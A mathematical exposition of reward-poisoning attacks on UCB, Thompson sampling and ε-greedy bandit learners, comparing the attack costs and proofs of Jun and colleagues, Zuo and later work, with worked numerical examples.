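# The minimum cost of reward-poisoning attacks on UCB and Thompson sampling bandits

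## The learners, the attacker and what an attack costs

A multi-armed bandit is a decision problem in which a learner repeatedly chooses among a fixed set of options without knowing their average rewards. After each choice, the learner sees only the reward from the option it chose. The name comes from "one-armed bandit", American slang for a slot machine, because the learner is like a gambler deciding which of several machines to play next. William Thompson studied the problem in 1933 with clinical trials in mind, where each new patient must get one of several treatments. *Regret Analysis of Stochastic and Nonstochastic Multi-armed Bandit Problems* (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi, 2012), an influential survey, lists other applications, including ad placement, website design and the routing of data packets.

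A reward-poisoning attack changes the rewards before they reach the learner, without touching its program, so that the learner settles on an option the attacker has chosen. For UCB and Thompson sampling, two standard learners, the total change needed over T rounds grows only like the square root of log T. *Near Optimal Adversarial Attack on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (Zuo, 2020) gives attacks that achieve this rate and lower bounds of the same order. Its final version appeared at AISTATS, a machine-learning conference, in 2024.

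### The bandit problem and regret

*A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treats choosing which article to show each visitor to Yahoo's front page as a bandit problem. Each article in the editors' pool is an arm, and showing it to a visitor is a pull. The reward is 1 if the visitor clicks and 0 otherwise, so an article's mean reward is its click-through rate. The paper's algorithm also uses information about each visitor. The plain bandit omits this information and keeps the same arms throughout.

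There are K arms, and arm a has a mean reward μₐ that the learner does not know. The game lasts T rounds, where T is called the horizon. In each round the learner pulls one arm and receives a random reward with that arm's mean, independent of all earlier rounds. The rewards are sub-Gaussian with noise scale σ, meaning their tails are no heavier than those of a Gaussian with standard deviation σ. Rewards that always lie between 0 and 1, such as clicks, are sub-Gaussian with σ = 1/2.

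A learner that always picked the article with the best record so far could lock on to a mediocre one after a few unlucky draws. A learner that kept sampling everything equally would waste most of its visitors. Regret measures how well a learner handles this tension. Write μ* for the largest mean and Nₐ(T) for the number of times the learner pulls arm a in T rounds. The regret is

R(T) = Σₐ (μ* − μₐ) · E[Nₐ(T)],

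the expected reward lost against always pulling the best arm. (Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi call this quantity pseudo-regret and keep the plain word for a stricter variant.) Suppose one article has a click-through rate of 5% and another of 4%, and the site shows the weaker one to 2,000 visitors out of 100,000. The regret is 0.01 × 2,000 = 20 clicks.

A learner's clean regret is its regret when nobody attacks it. Good learners keep it to the order of log T, which Li and colleagues note is the best possible. Linear regret, by contrast, is proportional to T, so the learner loses a constant amount per round on average, however long it runs.

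### Three learners

UCB, Thompson sampling and ε-greedy all begin by pulling each arm once, and they record each arm's average reward so far and its number of pulls N. They differ in how they then use these two numbers.

UCB, short for upper confidence bound, pulls in round t the arm with the largest value of

average + 3σ√(log t / N),

where log is the natural logarithm. The second term is the exploration bonus. It is large for an arm with few pulls, and it creeps upwards as t grows while the arm sits idle, so an arm that the learner has neglected for long enough gets another turn. Take σ = 1/2 and round 10,000. An arm with 100 pulls has a bonus of about 0.46 and an arm with 9,900 pulls a bonus of about 0.05, so the well-tried arm keeps its place only if its average is ahead by more than about 0.41.

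The constant 3σ comes from Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, the first paper to study these attacks. They set the free parameter in Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi's general family of UCB rules to 4.5. Zuo uses the same rule, so the attack costs in the two papers are directly comparable. Rangi, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Saving Stochastic Bandits from Poisoning Attacks via Limited Data Verification*, use rewards between 0 and 1 and a bonus of √(8 log t / N), which is nearly twice the 3σ version at σ = 1/2 but has the same order of growth.

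Thompson sampling replaces the bonus with a random draw. In each round, the Gaussian version draws one number for every arm from N(average, 1/N), the normal distribution centred on the arm's average with variance 1/N, and pulls the arm with the largest draw. The standard deviation of an arm's draw is 0.1 after 100 pulls and 0.01 after 10,000, so an arm with few pulls occasionally produces the largest draw, while draws for an arm with many pulls stay close to its average. The variance doesn't depend on the true noise scale σ, and the rule behaves as if every reward had noise scale 1. Published versions vary slightly. For instance, *Parallelizing Thompson Sampling* (2021) uses a variance of 1/(N + 1), a difference that fades after a few pulls.

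The simplest of the three is ε-greedy. In round t it explores with probability εₜ, pulling one of the K arms uniformly at random, and otherwise pulls the arm with the highest average reward so far. The usual schedule is εₜ = cK/t for some constant c (capped at 1 in the early rounds), so each arm has a c/t chance of an exploratory pull in round t. Over T rounds, that adds up to about c·log T exploratory pulls per arm, or about 14 for c = 1 and a million rounds. These pulls don't depend on the rewards, so an attacker who changes rewards can't influence them.

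### One round under attack

The attacker wants the learner to pull one particular arm, the target arm, in nearly every round. By convention this is arm K. The gap of another arm a is Δₐ = μₐ − μ_K, the amount by which it truly beats the target, and attacks are of interest when at least one gap is positive. Jun and colleagues set out the protocol that most later papers follow. A round runs like this:

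1. The learner chooses an arm by its rule.
2. The environment draws a reward from that arm.
3. The attacker sees the arm and the reward, and subtracts an amount α.
4. The learner receives what remains and updates the arm's average with it.

The attacker may choose α = 0, which leaves the reward unchanged, or a negative α, which raises it. Most published attacks lower the rewards of non-target arms and leave the target's rewards untouched. Each arm therefore has two averages: the pre-attack average of the rewards the environment drew, and the post-attack average of the rewards the learner received. The two differ by the total the attacker subtracted from that arm's rewards, divided by the number of times the arm was pulled. The learner sees only the post-attack average, while the attacker sees both. The attacker also knows σ and the learner's rule, but not the true means.

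Jun and colleagues note that on large sites, one component picks the article, another records the click, and a further step joins the two before the learner updates. An attacker with access to the join sees the arm and the reward and can rewrite the reward. In their example, the attacker could make the site show readers of one political leaning only articles that reinforce their views, or keep an important story from certain readers.

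Zeng, He and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection*, find the model unrealistic. They argue that an attacker on a restaurant app cannot overwrite the ratings of thousands of genuine customers, but can register fake accounts and rate any restaurant, including ones the app did not recommend that day. They also object that the model does not limit the size of α. In a click log of zeros and ones, an entry of −40 would stand out or fail a validity check. These objections are fair for an outsider, but the model is about right for an intruder inside the data pipeline, provided the pipeline accepts any number. The model's simplicity also makes exact answers possible.

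### Cost and success

The attack cost is the sum of |α| over all rounds, so turning three clicks into non-clicks costs 3. One change of size 50 costs the same as fifty changes of size 1, because the measure adds no penalty for conspicuous changes or for the number of interventions. Other papers define cost differently. Rangi and colleagues also count the rounds in which the attacker intervenes, and Zeng, Poon and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reward Suppression*, count the fake records an attacker adds to the learner's data before the learner starts. Converting between these units requires further assumptions.

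An attack succeeds if the learner pulls the target arm in T − o(T) of the T rounds, either in expectation or with high probability. Here o(T) is any quantity whose ratio to T goes to zero as T grows, so the other arms together get a vanishing share of the rounds. The cost must also be o(T), because otherwise the attacker could simply rewrite every reward. In a two-armed simulation of ten million rounds by Jun and colleagues, UCB pulled the inferior arm 156 times without an attack and in all but two rounds under attack.

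Some authors use a weaker criterion for success. Rangi and colleagues, for example, require only that the attack cause linear regret, which happens even if the learner pulls an inferior arm in just a tenth of all rounds. Since T − o(T) pulls of an inferior target always cause linear regret, a lower bound on the cost of causing linear regret also applies to the stricter goal, but a lower bound for the stricter goal may not apply to the weaker one.

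Whether the attacker knows the horizon T also matters. An attacker who knows that the game ends after a million rounds can plan for that length. In an anytime attack, the attacker doesn't know T, so the attack has to work for every horizon at once.

### Strong and weak attackers

The attacker in the protocol is strong, meaning that it sees the chosen arm and its reward before deciding the change. A weak attacker must decide before seeing which arm the learner chooses, so it has to specify a change for every arm in advance. *Corruption-Robust Linear Bandits* (2024) notes that a strong attacker's behaviour also amounts to such a list, and that the two attackers differ in how their cost is measured. The strong attacker's cost is the size of the change for the arm the learner pulls, while the weak attacker's cost is the size of the largest change on the list.

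*Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of how much the costs for strong and weak attackers can differ. Suppose the attacker wants the best arm to look poor whenever the learner tries it. A strong attacker corrupts the arm's reward only in the rounds where the learner pulls it, perhaps log T of them. A weak attacker can't tell which rounds those will be, so it has to corrupt the arm's reward in every round, at a total cost of order T.

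The illustration assumes that the attacker cannot predict the learner's choices. UCB draws no random numbers, so a weak attacker who knows the rule and the past rewards can work out the next arm and change only that arm's reward. The strong attacker then has an advantage only if it sees the reward before choosing the change and the weak attacker does not. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy use randomness to choose arms, so the weak attacker cannot always predict the next arm, and the strong attacker keeps the advantage of seeing which arm was chosen.

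Papers use these terms differently. Wang and colleagues call the weak attacker "medium" and use "weak" for an adversary who decides everything before the game begins, while *Nearly Minimax Optimal Regret for Adversarial Linear Bandits with Strong Corruptions* (2026) uses "strong" and "weak" as defined here. Jun and colleagues, Zuo, and Rangi and colleagues all assume a strong attacker in their attacks.

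### How far an average can stray

An attacker who does not know the true means has to work from averages, and averages of noisy rewards are themselves noisy. Nearly every proof about these attacks therefore starts from one statement about the noise. Choose a small failure probability δ and define

β(n) = √( (2σ²/n) · log(π²Kn²/(3δ)) ).

Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every arm's pre-attack average stays within β(n) of its true mean throughout the game, where n is the number of times the arm has been pulled so far. The event that all the averages stay within these bounds is called the concentration event. Jun and colleagues proved the probability bound by assigning each arm and each n a small failure probability. These probabilities shrink like 1/n² and add up to δ, and the π² in the formula comes from that sum.

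The width β(n) is a conservative bound. With two arms, σ = 1 and δ = 0.05, it is about 3.1 after one pull, 0.53 after 100 and 0.07 after 10,000.

Because the event covers every n at once, it holds for every horizon, however the learner or the attacker influences the number of pulls. It concerns the rewards as the environment drew them, so no attack can invalidate it. An attacker can therefore rely on it too, and can safely use the target's average minus a multiple of β as the level below which to push the other arms' averages.

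### Orders of growth

Results about attack cost describe how the cost grows with T while the number of arms, the noise and the gaps stay fixed. A cost is O(log T) if it is at most some constant times log T for all large T, Ω(log T) if it is at least some positive constant times log T for all large T, and Θ(log T) if both hold. We can prove an O bound on the minimum cost by giving one successful attack that stays within the bound. An Ω bound is a lower bound, so proving it requires showing that every possible attack with a lower cost fails.

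A hat on the O, as in Ô(√log T), means that the statement ignores factors of log log T. Ignoring them is harmless in the limit but less so at realistic horizons. At T = 1,000,000, log T is 13.8, √log T is 3.7 and log log T is 2.6. Then √log T × log log T is 9.8, not far below log T. Still, √log T grows very slowly. Squaring the horizon, from a million rounds to a trillion, doubles log T but raises √log T by only 41%.

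The table gives the orders as published. For UCB with rewards between 0 and 1, the attacker must also keep every altered reward in that range, and an attack succeeds if it makes the learner's regret linear.

| Learner | Rewards | Cost that is enough | Cost that every attack needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | unbounded | Ô(√log T), Zuo | Ω(√log T), Zuo |
| Gaussian Thompson sampling | unbounded | Ô(√log T), Zuo | Ω(√log T), Zuo |
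| ε-greedy with εₜ = cK/t | unbounded | Ô(log T), Jun and colleagues | Ω(log T), Zuo |
| UCB | between 0 and 1 | O(log T), Rangi and colleagues | Ω(log T), Rangi and colleagues |

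## Why a few large changes cost less than many small ones

Changes that add up to the same attack cost can have very different effects on UCB. The further an attacker pushes an arm's average down, the longer UCB goes without pulling that arm, and the attack cost grows only when UCB pulls it again. This effect produces the square root in √log T, which can be derived with a short calculation that ignores noise.

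### Margin times pulls

Suppose the attacker holds a non-target arm's post-attack average at a margin g below the target's average, and renews the change after every pull so that the margin stays the same. Once the target has most of the pulls, its exploration bonus is close to zero. UCB then returns to the other arm only when that arm's bonus makes up for the margin:

3σ√(log t / N) ≥ g, which is the same as N ≤ 9σ² log t / g².

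Over T rounds the arm therefore collects about 9σ² log T / g² pulls.

The attacker must also bring the arm's average down from its true mean to g below the target's mean, a drop of Δ + g. Lowering an average of N rewards by that much means subtracting N(Δ + g) in total, or Δ + g per pull. Multiplying the number of pulls by the price of each gives

cost ≈ (9σ² log T / g²) · (Δ + g) = 9σ² log T · (Δ/g² + 1/g).

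Both terms fall as the margin g grows, because doubling g at most doubles the cost per pull but cuts the number of pulls to a quarter. The total cost stops falling at g = 3σ√log T, where only one pull is left and the cost is Δ + 3σ√log T. No attack can prevent that pull, because UCB starts by trying every arm once, so a larger margin only increases the cost.

The table works this out for a million rounds with σ = 1 and Δ = 1.

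| Margin g | Pulls of the non-target arm | Attack cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 497 | 746 |
| 1 | 124 | 249 |
| 3 | 14 | 55 |
| 5 | 5 | 30 |
| 11.15 | 1 | 12.15 |
| 20 | 1 | 21 |

The lowest-cost attack in the table is also conspicuous. The learner receives one reward about eleven noise scales below the target's typical range, then doesn't pull that arm again for a million rounds.

We can also start from the number of pulls. To silence an arm after n pulls, the attacker needs a margin of 3σ√(log T / n), so the cost is

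n · (Δ + 3σ√(log T / n)) = nΔ + 3σ√(n log T).

Both terms rise with n, so the cost is lowest at n = 1. The saving doesn't require a gap between the arms. Even if they were equally good (Δ = 0), suppressing the arm after 100 pulls would cost ten times as much as suppressing it after one.

Solving the same condition for t instead of N gives the round in which UCB next pulls the arm, roughly exp(N g² / 9σ²). Zeng and colleagues prove a version of this in their 2025 paper on fake data. They write the margin as 3σδ₀, add an allowance for noise, and show that after N pulls of an arm, UCB with high probability does not pull it again before round exp(Nδ₀²). At a margin of 3 with σ = 1, each wait is about e times as long as the one before. The arm's last three pulls in a million-round game come near rounds 60,000, 163,000 and 442,000, and the next would come at about round 1.2 million.

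Ignoring the noise is reasonable when estimating pull counts. *Inference with the Upper Confidence Bound Algorithm* (2024) studies UCB without an attacker, using a bonus of √(2 log T / N). It bounds an inferior arm's bonus above and below, and the bounds converge as T grows, so the arm's pull count approaches 2 log T / Δ², where Δ is its distance from the best arm. The logarithmic count is therefore accurate to first order, not just an upper bound. *Thompson sampling* (2026) likewise finds that the pull counts of UCB1, a common version of UCB, behave essentially as if the rewards had no noise. Under attack, the margin g replaces Δ. Noise still affects the cost of each pull. In the one-pull attack, the reward that the attacker has to lower is random, so the cost of 12.15 could easily be one higher or lower.

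### Attacks that use the true means

An attacker who knew the true means could set any margin ε > 0 directly. Jun and colleagues call this the oracle attack and use it as a baseline. Whenever the learner pulls a non-target arm a, the attacker subtracts Δₐ + ε from the reward, or nothing if the arm is already at least ε worse than the target. The learner then faces an ordinary bandit problem in which the target is the best arm.

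Any learner with logarithmic regret will find the best arm. Each pull of an arm whose mean reward is ε below the best arm's adds ε to the regret, so if the regret is at most C log T, the learner pulls that arm at most (C/ε) log T times. The attack cost is then of order log T. The attacker doesn't need to know the learner's rule but does need to know the arms' mean rewards, which is why Jun and colleagues consider the attack impractical.

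In the main text, the margin ε is a small constant, but an appendix gives the best ε against UCB when the attacker knows T. This ε grows like √log T and lowers the cost to order K√log T. The improvement from log T to √log T therefore comes from the size of the margin, whether or not the attacker knows the means.

A cruder method, the constant attack, doesn't require the arms' mean rewards. The attacker subtracts the same amount A from every non-target reward. Jun and colleagues prove that this succeeds only if A exceeds the largest gap between another arm's mean and the target's. Suppose two arms beat the target by 0.2 and by 1, and A = 0.8. The second arm still looks better than the target by 0.2, so UCB chooses it in almost every round, and the attacker subtracts 0.8 each time without making UCB switch to the target. An attacker who doesn't know the gaps can't be sure of avoiding this.

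Jun and colleagues also object that A may be far larger than some of the gaps, so the attacker subtracts more than necessary on those arms. Against UCB, this is true of each pull, but the total can still be smaller because UCB pulls the arm less often. Take an arm with a gap of 0.2, σ = 1 and a million rounds. Subtracting A = 1.2 per pull leaves a margin of 1, and UCB pulls the arm 124 times, for a total of about 149. An oracle attack with ε = 0.1 subtracts only 0.3 per pull, but UCB pulls the arm about 12,400 times, for a total of about 3,730. The published bound for the constant attack, O(A log T), doesn't show this effect because it omits a constant factor that shrinks as the margin widens.

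### Why not raise the target instead?

So far the attacker has lowered the rewards of competing arms. If the attacker instead raised the target's rewards, as a seller does by buying five-star reviews, the cost would be linear in T, as Jun and colleagues point out. A successful attack makes the learner pull the target in nearly all T rounds, and each time the attacker would have to add at least the largest gap to the target's reward.

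Simulations compared lowering the better arm's rewards with raising the target arm's, using two arms with means 1 and 0, σ = 0.1 and 10,000 rounds. Lowering the better arm's rewards by 1.2 puts the target ahead by 0.2, and the noise-free formula then gives about 21 pulls of the other arm and a cost of about 25. Raising the target's rewards by 1.2 costs about 12,000. As expected, the simulated cost grew logarithmically with the number of rounds when the better arm's rewards were lowered and linearly when the target's were raised.

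A single very large boost to the target arm at the start has only a temporary effect, because the learner's later pulls of that arm dilute it. After N pulls, a boost of size B adds B/N to the target's average, so the advantage drops below the gap Δ once N exceeds B/Δ. A large reduction to a competing arm's reward lasts, because the learner stops pulling that arm and collects no new rewards to dilute it.

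Feng, Parkes and Xu (2019), in *The Intrinsic Robustness of Stochastic Bandits to Strategic Manipulation*, make this precise. They had in mind restaurants that offer discounts to earn better ratings, and modelled each arm as a player that can alter only its own rewards, up to a total budget B. Under UCB, an arm that falls short of the best arm by Δ gets at most

max(3B/Δ, 81σ² log T / Δ²) + 3

pulls in expectation, however cleverly it times its spending. For Δ = 1, σ = 1 and a million rounds, an arm that wants half the pulls needs a budget of at least 167,000 or so. Feng and colleagues also prove that the arm does best by spending everything at its first pull. Big early changes are thus the right choice here too, but they can't get round the linear cost. Thompson sampling and ε-greedy obey bounds of the same order, so all three learners are robust against an attacker who can't touch the best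 arm's rewards.

The advice to lower the other arms' rewards and leave the target's alone assumes that rewards can be lowered without limit. Zeng and colleagues (2026) consider rewards on a fixed scale and an attacker who adds fake records before the learner starts. No average can fall below the bottom of the scale, so if the target's own mean is close to the bottom, the available margin g is small. The count 9σ² log T / g² grows without bound as g approaches zero, so the attacker has to raise the target's average to make room. Raising it by g against the genuine rewards of T rounds takes a number of records proportional to T·g, while suppressing the competitors takes a number proportional to 1/g². The total is smallest when two thirds of the records go to the target, and it then grows like T^(2/3) · (K log T)^(1/3). This is faster than any power of log T, though the fake records still become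 a vanishing share of the rounds as T grows.

### The 2018 attack on UCB

An attacker who doesn't know the means can still hold a margin by measuring it from the target's observed average. Jun and colleagues built their attack on UCB this way. The attacker leaves the first K rounds, one per arm, alone. From then on, after each pull of a non-target arm, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount that brings the arm's post-attack average down to

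(target's average) − 2β(N_K) − Δ₀,

where N_K is the number of times the learner has pulled the target, β is the width from the concentration event, and Δ₀ is a parameter that the attacker chooses. If the average is already that low, the attacker does nothing.

The term 2β(N_K) accounts for sampling error in the target arm's average reward. That average may be as much as β above the true mean when the attacker sets the level, and may later fall to β below it. The extra 2β(N_K) ensures that the margin never drops below Δ₀ while the other arm is not being pulled.

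The rest of the proof repeats the noise-free calculation. If UCB returns in round t to an arm with N pulls, then the arm's bonus must exceed the target's bonus by at least Δ₀. It follows that 3σ√(log t / N) > Δ₀, and so N < 9σ² log t / Δ₀². Jun and colleagues' theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every non-target arm gets at most

n₀ = 2 + (9σ² / Δ₀²) · log T

pulls. On the same event, the attack cost is at most the sum over the non-target arms of

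n₀ · (Δₐ + Δ₀ + 4β(n₀)),

with Δₐ set to zero for any arm that is worse than the target. (They write the β part out in full, as a separate square-root term.) Two of the four widths are the attacker's own allowance. The third covers a target average that is too low when the attacker sets the level, and the fourth covers a non-target arm whose genuine rewards have been luckily high.

The 2 in n₀ arises because the attacker leaves the first K rounds unaltered. When UCB pulls the unaltered arm a second time, the attacker must lower the average of two rewards by changing only one. This is the case n = 2 in the noise-free formula. With σ = 1, Δ = 1 and T = 10⁶ rounds, the attack cost is 2 + 3√(2 log T), about 17.8, compared with 12.15 for an attacker who alters the first reward.

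### Choosing the margin when the horizon is known

The parameter Δ₀ decides how fast the cost grows with T. If it is a constant of about the size of σ, then n₀ grows like log T and the price per pull stays roughly fixed, so the total is

Ô(log T · Σₐ Δₐ + σK log T).

This cost is logarithmic in T, like that of the oracle attack with constant ε. If the attacker knows T and chooses Δ₀ of order σ√log T, then n₀ is a constant and each pull costs about Δₐ + Δ₀. The total becomes Ô(Kσ√log T), plus a multiple of the sum of the gaps that doesn't grow with T. A still larger Δ₀ gains nothing, as Jun and colleagues note, because the number of times the arms are pulled is already bounded.

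The guarantees are looser than the noise-free costs, but they also fall as Δ₀ grows. For two arms with σ = 1, Δ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a million rounds, the theorem bounds the cost at about 495 for Δ₀ = 1, 136 for Δ₀ = 3 and 63 for Δ₀ = 11.15. In simulations of ten million rounds with σ = 0.1, Jun and colleagues also found that the cost fell as they raised Δ₀. Much of the cost accumulated near the beginning, and it grew slowly after that.

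The difference grows with the horizon. When the horizon increases from a million rounds to a trillion, the noise-free cost at a margin of 1 doubles from 249 to 497. An attacker who knows the new horizon raises the margin from 11.15 to 15.77, and the cost rises only from 12.15 to 16.77.

An attacker who doesn't know T can't pick this margin. A margin chosen for a million rounds is larger than necessary if the game stops after a thousand. If the game continues, UCB returns to the arm soon after round 1,000,000 and again after about a trillion rounds, and the attacker must make another full-sized change each time. These visits are rare, but their number grows in proportion to log T, as it does for any margin fixed in advance. Jun and colleagues left open whether an attacker who doesn't know the horizon could also keep the cost growing more slowly than log T. Zuo later showed that this is possible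 with an anytime attack, whose margin grows with each pull of the arm.

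## Attacking UCB without knowing the horizon

An attacker who doesn't know T can't permanently stop UCB from pulling an arm, because the arm's exploration bonus grows without limit while it goes unpulled. With a fixed margin, UCB pulls the arm often enough that the attack cost grows like log T. Zuo instead multiplies the margin by about e at every pull, which makes later pulls so rare that the cost grows only slightly faster than √log T.

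### How fast the margin should grow

A short calculation, which is not in Zuo's paper, shows why the growth has to be exponential. Ignore noise and the target's own small bonus, and suppose the attacker leaves the arm at a margin gₙ after its n-th pull. UCB returns when the bonus reaches the margin, which happens when

log t = n · (gₙ / 3σ)².

By then the attacker has subtracted n(Δ + gₙ) in total. This includes earlier subtractions, because they are still part of the arm's average.

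If the margin grows in proportion to the number of pulls, gₙ = 3σn, the condition becomes log t = n³. UCB makes about (log T)^(1/3) pulls by round T, and the margin contributes 3σn², or about 3σ(log T)^(2/3), to the cost. The same steps give the other rows of the table.

| Margin after n pulls | Pulls by round T, in order | Cost of the margin, in order |
|---|---|---|
| 3σ | log T | σ log T |
| 3σn | (log T)^(1/3) | σ(log T)^(2/3) |
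| 3σn² | (log T)^(1/5) | σ(log T)^(3/5) |
| 3σeⁿ | log log T | σ√(log T · log log T) |

With a margin of 3σnᵖ, the exponent of log T is (p + 1)/(2p + 1), which is above 1/2 for every p. A margin that grows exponentially in n lowers the exponent to 1/2 but introduces a log log factor.

Growing the margin even faster doesn't help. Suppose the attacker squares the margin, measured in units of 3σ, at every pull of the arm. UCB pulls the arm again when the squared margin times n equals log t, so the new margin is (log t)/n. The attack cost is this margin times the number of pulls, which is again of order log T. It is this high because the new margin keeps UCB away from the arm for far longer than the game has lasted so far.

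### Zuo's attack

The attacker leaves the target's rewards alone. Whenever UCB pulls another arm a, the attacker subtracts the smallest amount, possibly zero, that brings the arm's post-attack average down to

(target's average) − 2β(N_K) − 3σ·exp(Nₐ),

where Nₐ is the arm's number of pulls. The term 2β(N_K) is the same allowance for sampling error as in the 2018 attack by Jun and colleagues. The only change to the formula is that 3σ·exp(Nₐ) replaces their fixed parameter Δ₀.

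Zuo assumes for convenience that UCB pulls the target arm in the first round, which gives the attacker an average reward to compare the other arms against. The attack can then begin with the first pull of each non-target arm, whereas Jun and colleagues left the first K rounds unaltered. The attacker must know the number of arms, σ and the learner's rule, and must choose a failure probability δ, but doesn't need to know the horizon or the true means.

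The size of each subtraction follows from the definition of an average. Suppose an arm has been pulled once, its post-attack average is −3 and the target's average is 0. UCB pulls the arm again and draws a genuine reward of 1. If the attacker wants the new average to be −8.15, the two rewards must add up to −16.3. They add up to −2, so the attacker subtracts 14.3. This second subtraction is larger than the new margin because it also has to make up for the first reward, which is above the new average and which the attacker can no longer change.

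### Why UCB pulls an arm so rarely

Zuo's central lemma, proved by contradiction, is that on the concentration event, UCB has pulled each non-target arm at most ½ log log t times (rounded up) by round t.

Let m = ⌈½ log log t⌉, and suppose UCB makes the arm's m-th pull in round t₀. Since exp(½ log log t) = √log t, the attacker has now pushed the arm at least

2β(N_K) + 3σ√log t

below the target's average. Suppose UCB pulls the arm again in some round t₁, no later than t. The arm's average has not changed in the meantime. Its bonus in round t₁ is 3σ√(log t₁ / m), which is at most 3σ√log t. Adding the bonus to the average therefore gives at most the target's average in round t₀ minus 2β(N_K).

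On the concentration event, the target's average has fallen by at most the allowance of 2β(N_K) since t₀. So the other arm's average plus bonus is no higher than the target's current average, and is therefore lower than the target's average plus its own bonus. UCB would have chosen the target, which contradicts the assumption.

The bound is very small at any realistic horizon. It is 2 for both a million and a trillion rounds, and only 3 for 10¹⁰⁰ rounds. The argument doesn't depend on when the game ends, so the bound holds at every horizon at once. The attack is therefore anytime, meaning the attacker doesn't need to know the horizon.

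The algorithm and the proof don't quite match, however. Zuo defines Nₐ(t) as the number of pulls before round t, so the algorithm divides by Nₐ(t) + 1 when it computes the new average. The margin after the first pull is therefore 3σ·e⁰ = 3σ. But the proof also counts the current pull, so its margin is 3σeᵐ after the m-th pull and 3σe after the first. With the algorithm's definition, the margin reaches 3σ√log t one pull later, so the bound in the lemma should be ⌈½ log log t⌉ + 1. The order of growth is the same, but the pull times and costs differ a good deal.

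### From pull counts to cost

The post-attack average equals the pre-attack average minus the total subtraction divided by the number of pulls. In a round where the attacker intervenes, the post-attack average also sits exactly at the level the attacker chose. Setting the two expressions equal gives, on the proof's count,

(total subtraction) / Nₐ = (pre-attack average) − (target's average) + 2β(N_K) + 3σ·exp(Nₐ).

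On the concentration event, the difference between the two averages is at most Δₐ⁺ + β(Nₐ) + β(N_K), where Δₐ⁺ is the gap, or zero if the arm is worse than the target. UCB pulls an arm with a lower average only if that arm has fewer pulls than the target, so each β(N_K) is at most β(Nₐ) and the sampling errors add up to no more than 4β(Nₐ). The lemma limits Nₐ to ½ log log t + 1, so exp(Nₐ) is at most e√log t. The cost on one arm is therefore at most

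Nₐ · (Δₐ⁺ + 4β(Nₐ) + 3eσ√log t).

Zuo's theorem follows by adding up the non-target arms. With probability at least 1 − δ, for every T, UCB pulls each non-target arm O(log log T) times and the attack costs

Ô(Kσ√log T + Σₐ Δₐ⁺).

The hat notation omits the factor Nₐ, which multiplies both terms, so the gap term also grows with T, at rate log log T. Each pull adds the arm's gap to the attack cost, so when the gap is large, additional pulls raise the cost substantially even if the noise is small.

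### When the pulls come

The following times and costs apply the noise-free calculation to Zuo's margins, omitting the allowance 2β, with σ = 1 and Δ = 1. With pulls counted as in the proof, the margin after one pull of a non-target arm is 3e, and UCB pulls that arm again when log t = e² ≈ 7.39, around round 1,618. After this second pull, the margin is 3e², and UCB next pulls the arm when log t = 2e⁴ ≈ 109.

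| Pull of the non-target arm | Proof's count: earliest round | Cost so far | Algorithm's count: earliest round | Cost so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | start of the game | 9.2 | start of the game | 4.0 |
| Second | 1,618 | 46.3 | almost at once | 18.3 |
| Third | about 10⁴⁷ | 184 | 2.6 million | 69.5 |

Over a million rounds, the attack cost is therefore 18.3 using the algorithm's count and 46.3 using the proof's, compared with 12.15 for an attacker who knows the horizon. Over a trillion rounds, the costs are 69.5 and 46.3, compared with 16.77. A fixed margin of 1 has a much higher cost, 249 over a million rounds and 497 over a trillion. The anytime attacker's excess cost is greatest just after a pull. Using the proof's count, the attack on the second pull prevents another for 10⁴⁷ rounds, far longer than the game will last.

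The attacker adds the allowance 2β to protect against sampling error, but when the error is small, the allowance acts as extra margin. The effect is largest early on, because when UCB first pulls the non-target arm, the target has usually been pulled only about once and β is at its widest. With two arms and δ = 0.05, 2β(1) is about 6.2, so the first margin on the algorithm's count is 9.2 instead of 3. If the target's first reward is close to its mean, the second pull then comes around round 13,400. On the proof's count, the first margin is 14.4 and the second pull comes after about ten billion rounds, so the attack cost over a million rounds is only about 15.4.

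### A smaller hidden factor

One step in Zuo's proof can be improved. The bonus of an arm with N pulls is 3σ√(log t / N), and the proof replaces it with the larger 3σ√log t. Keeping the factor 1/N rules out a third pull until about round 10⁴⁷, instead of about round 5 × 10²³, and also lowers the bound on the cost. The derivation below uses the proof's count but is not in the paper.

Before the n-th pull, the arm has n − 1 pulls and a margin of 3σe^(n−1). UCB makes the n-th pull only when 3σ√(log t / (n − 1)) reaches that margin. If the arm has n pulls by round T, then

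(n − 1) · e^(2(n−1)) ≤ log T.

Write m = n − 1, and take m to be at least 1. The inequality has two consequences:

eᵐ ≤ √(log T / m) and m ≤ ½ log log T.

The part of the cost that comes from the margin is n · 3σeⁿ, which equals 3eσ(m + 1)eᵐ. Using the first consequence, and the fact that m + 1 is at most 2m, this is no more than

6eσ√(m log T).

The second consequence turns it into

6eσ√(½ · log T · log log T).

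So this cost is of order σ√(log T · log log T). The hidden factor is √(log log T), whereas Zuo's proof gives log log T. For a trillion rounds, log log T is 3.3 and its square root is 1.8.

The argument also holds with noise, which the 2025 result by Zeng and colleagues already takes into account. They show that after N pulls of an arm with a margin of 3σδ₀, UCB does not pull it again until at least round exp(Nδ₀²). They use a constant δ₀, but setting δ₀ = exp(N) turns their condition into Zuo's and makes the waiting time exp(N · e^(2N)), as in the noise-free calculation. The other two parts of the attack cost, NΔ⁺ and 4Nβ(N), depend on T only through the number of pulls and grow more slowly than √log T.

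### Other growth rates

The margin can grow by any factor θ above 1 at each pull, not just e. If it is 3σθⁿ after n pulls, the argument in Zuo's lemma bounds the number of pulls by ⌈log_θ √log t⌉. For a million rounds, that is 14 pulls with θ = 1.1 and 2 with θ = e, so e looks much better.

With the factor 1/N restored, the difference is smaller and can have either sign. In the noise-free game with σ = 1 and Δ = 1, a growth factor of 1.1 leads to six pulls in a million rounds and a cost of 37.9, compared with 46.3 for a growth factor of e. Over a trillion rounds, it leads to eight pulls and a cost of 59.4, while the cost for e is still 46.3. With a slowly growing margin, less of the cost goes to keeping the arm unpulled for longer than necessary, but UCB pulls the arm more often, and each pull adds another Δ to the cost.

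In the long run, the cost of the margin just after a pull is approximately

3σ · θ / √(2 log θ) · √(log T · log log T).

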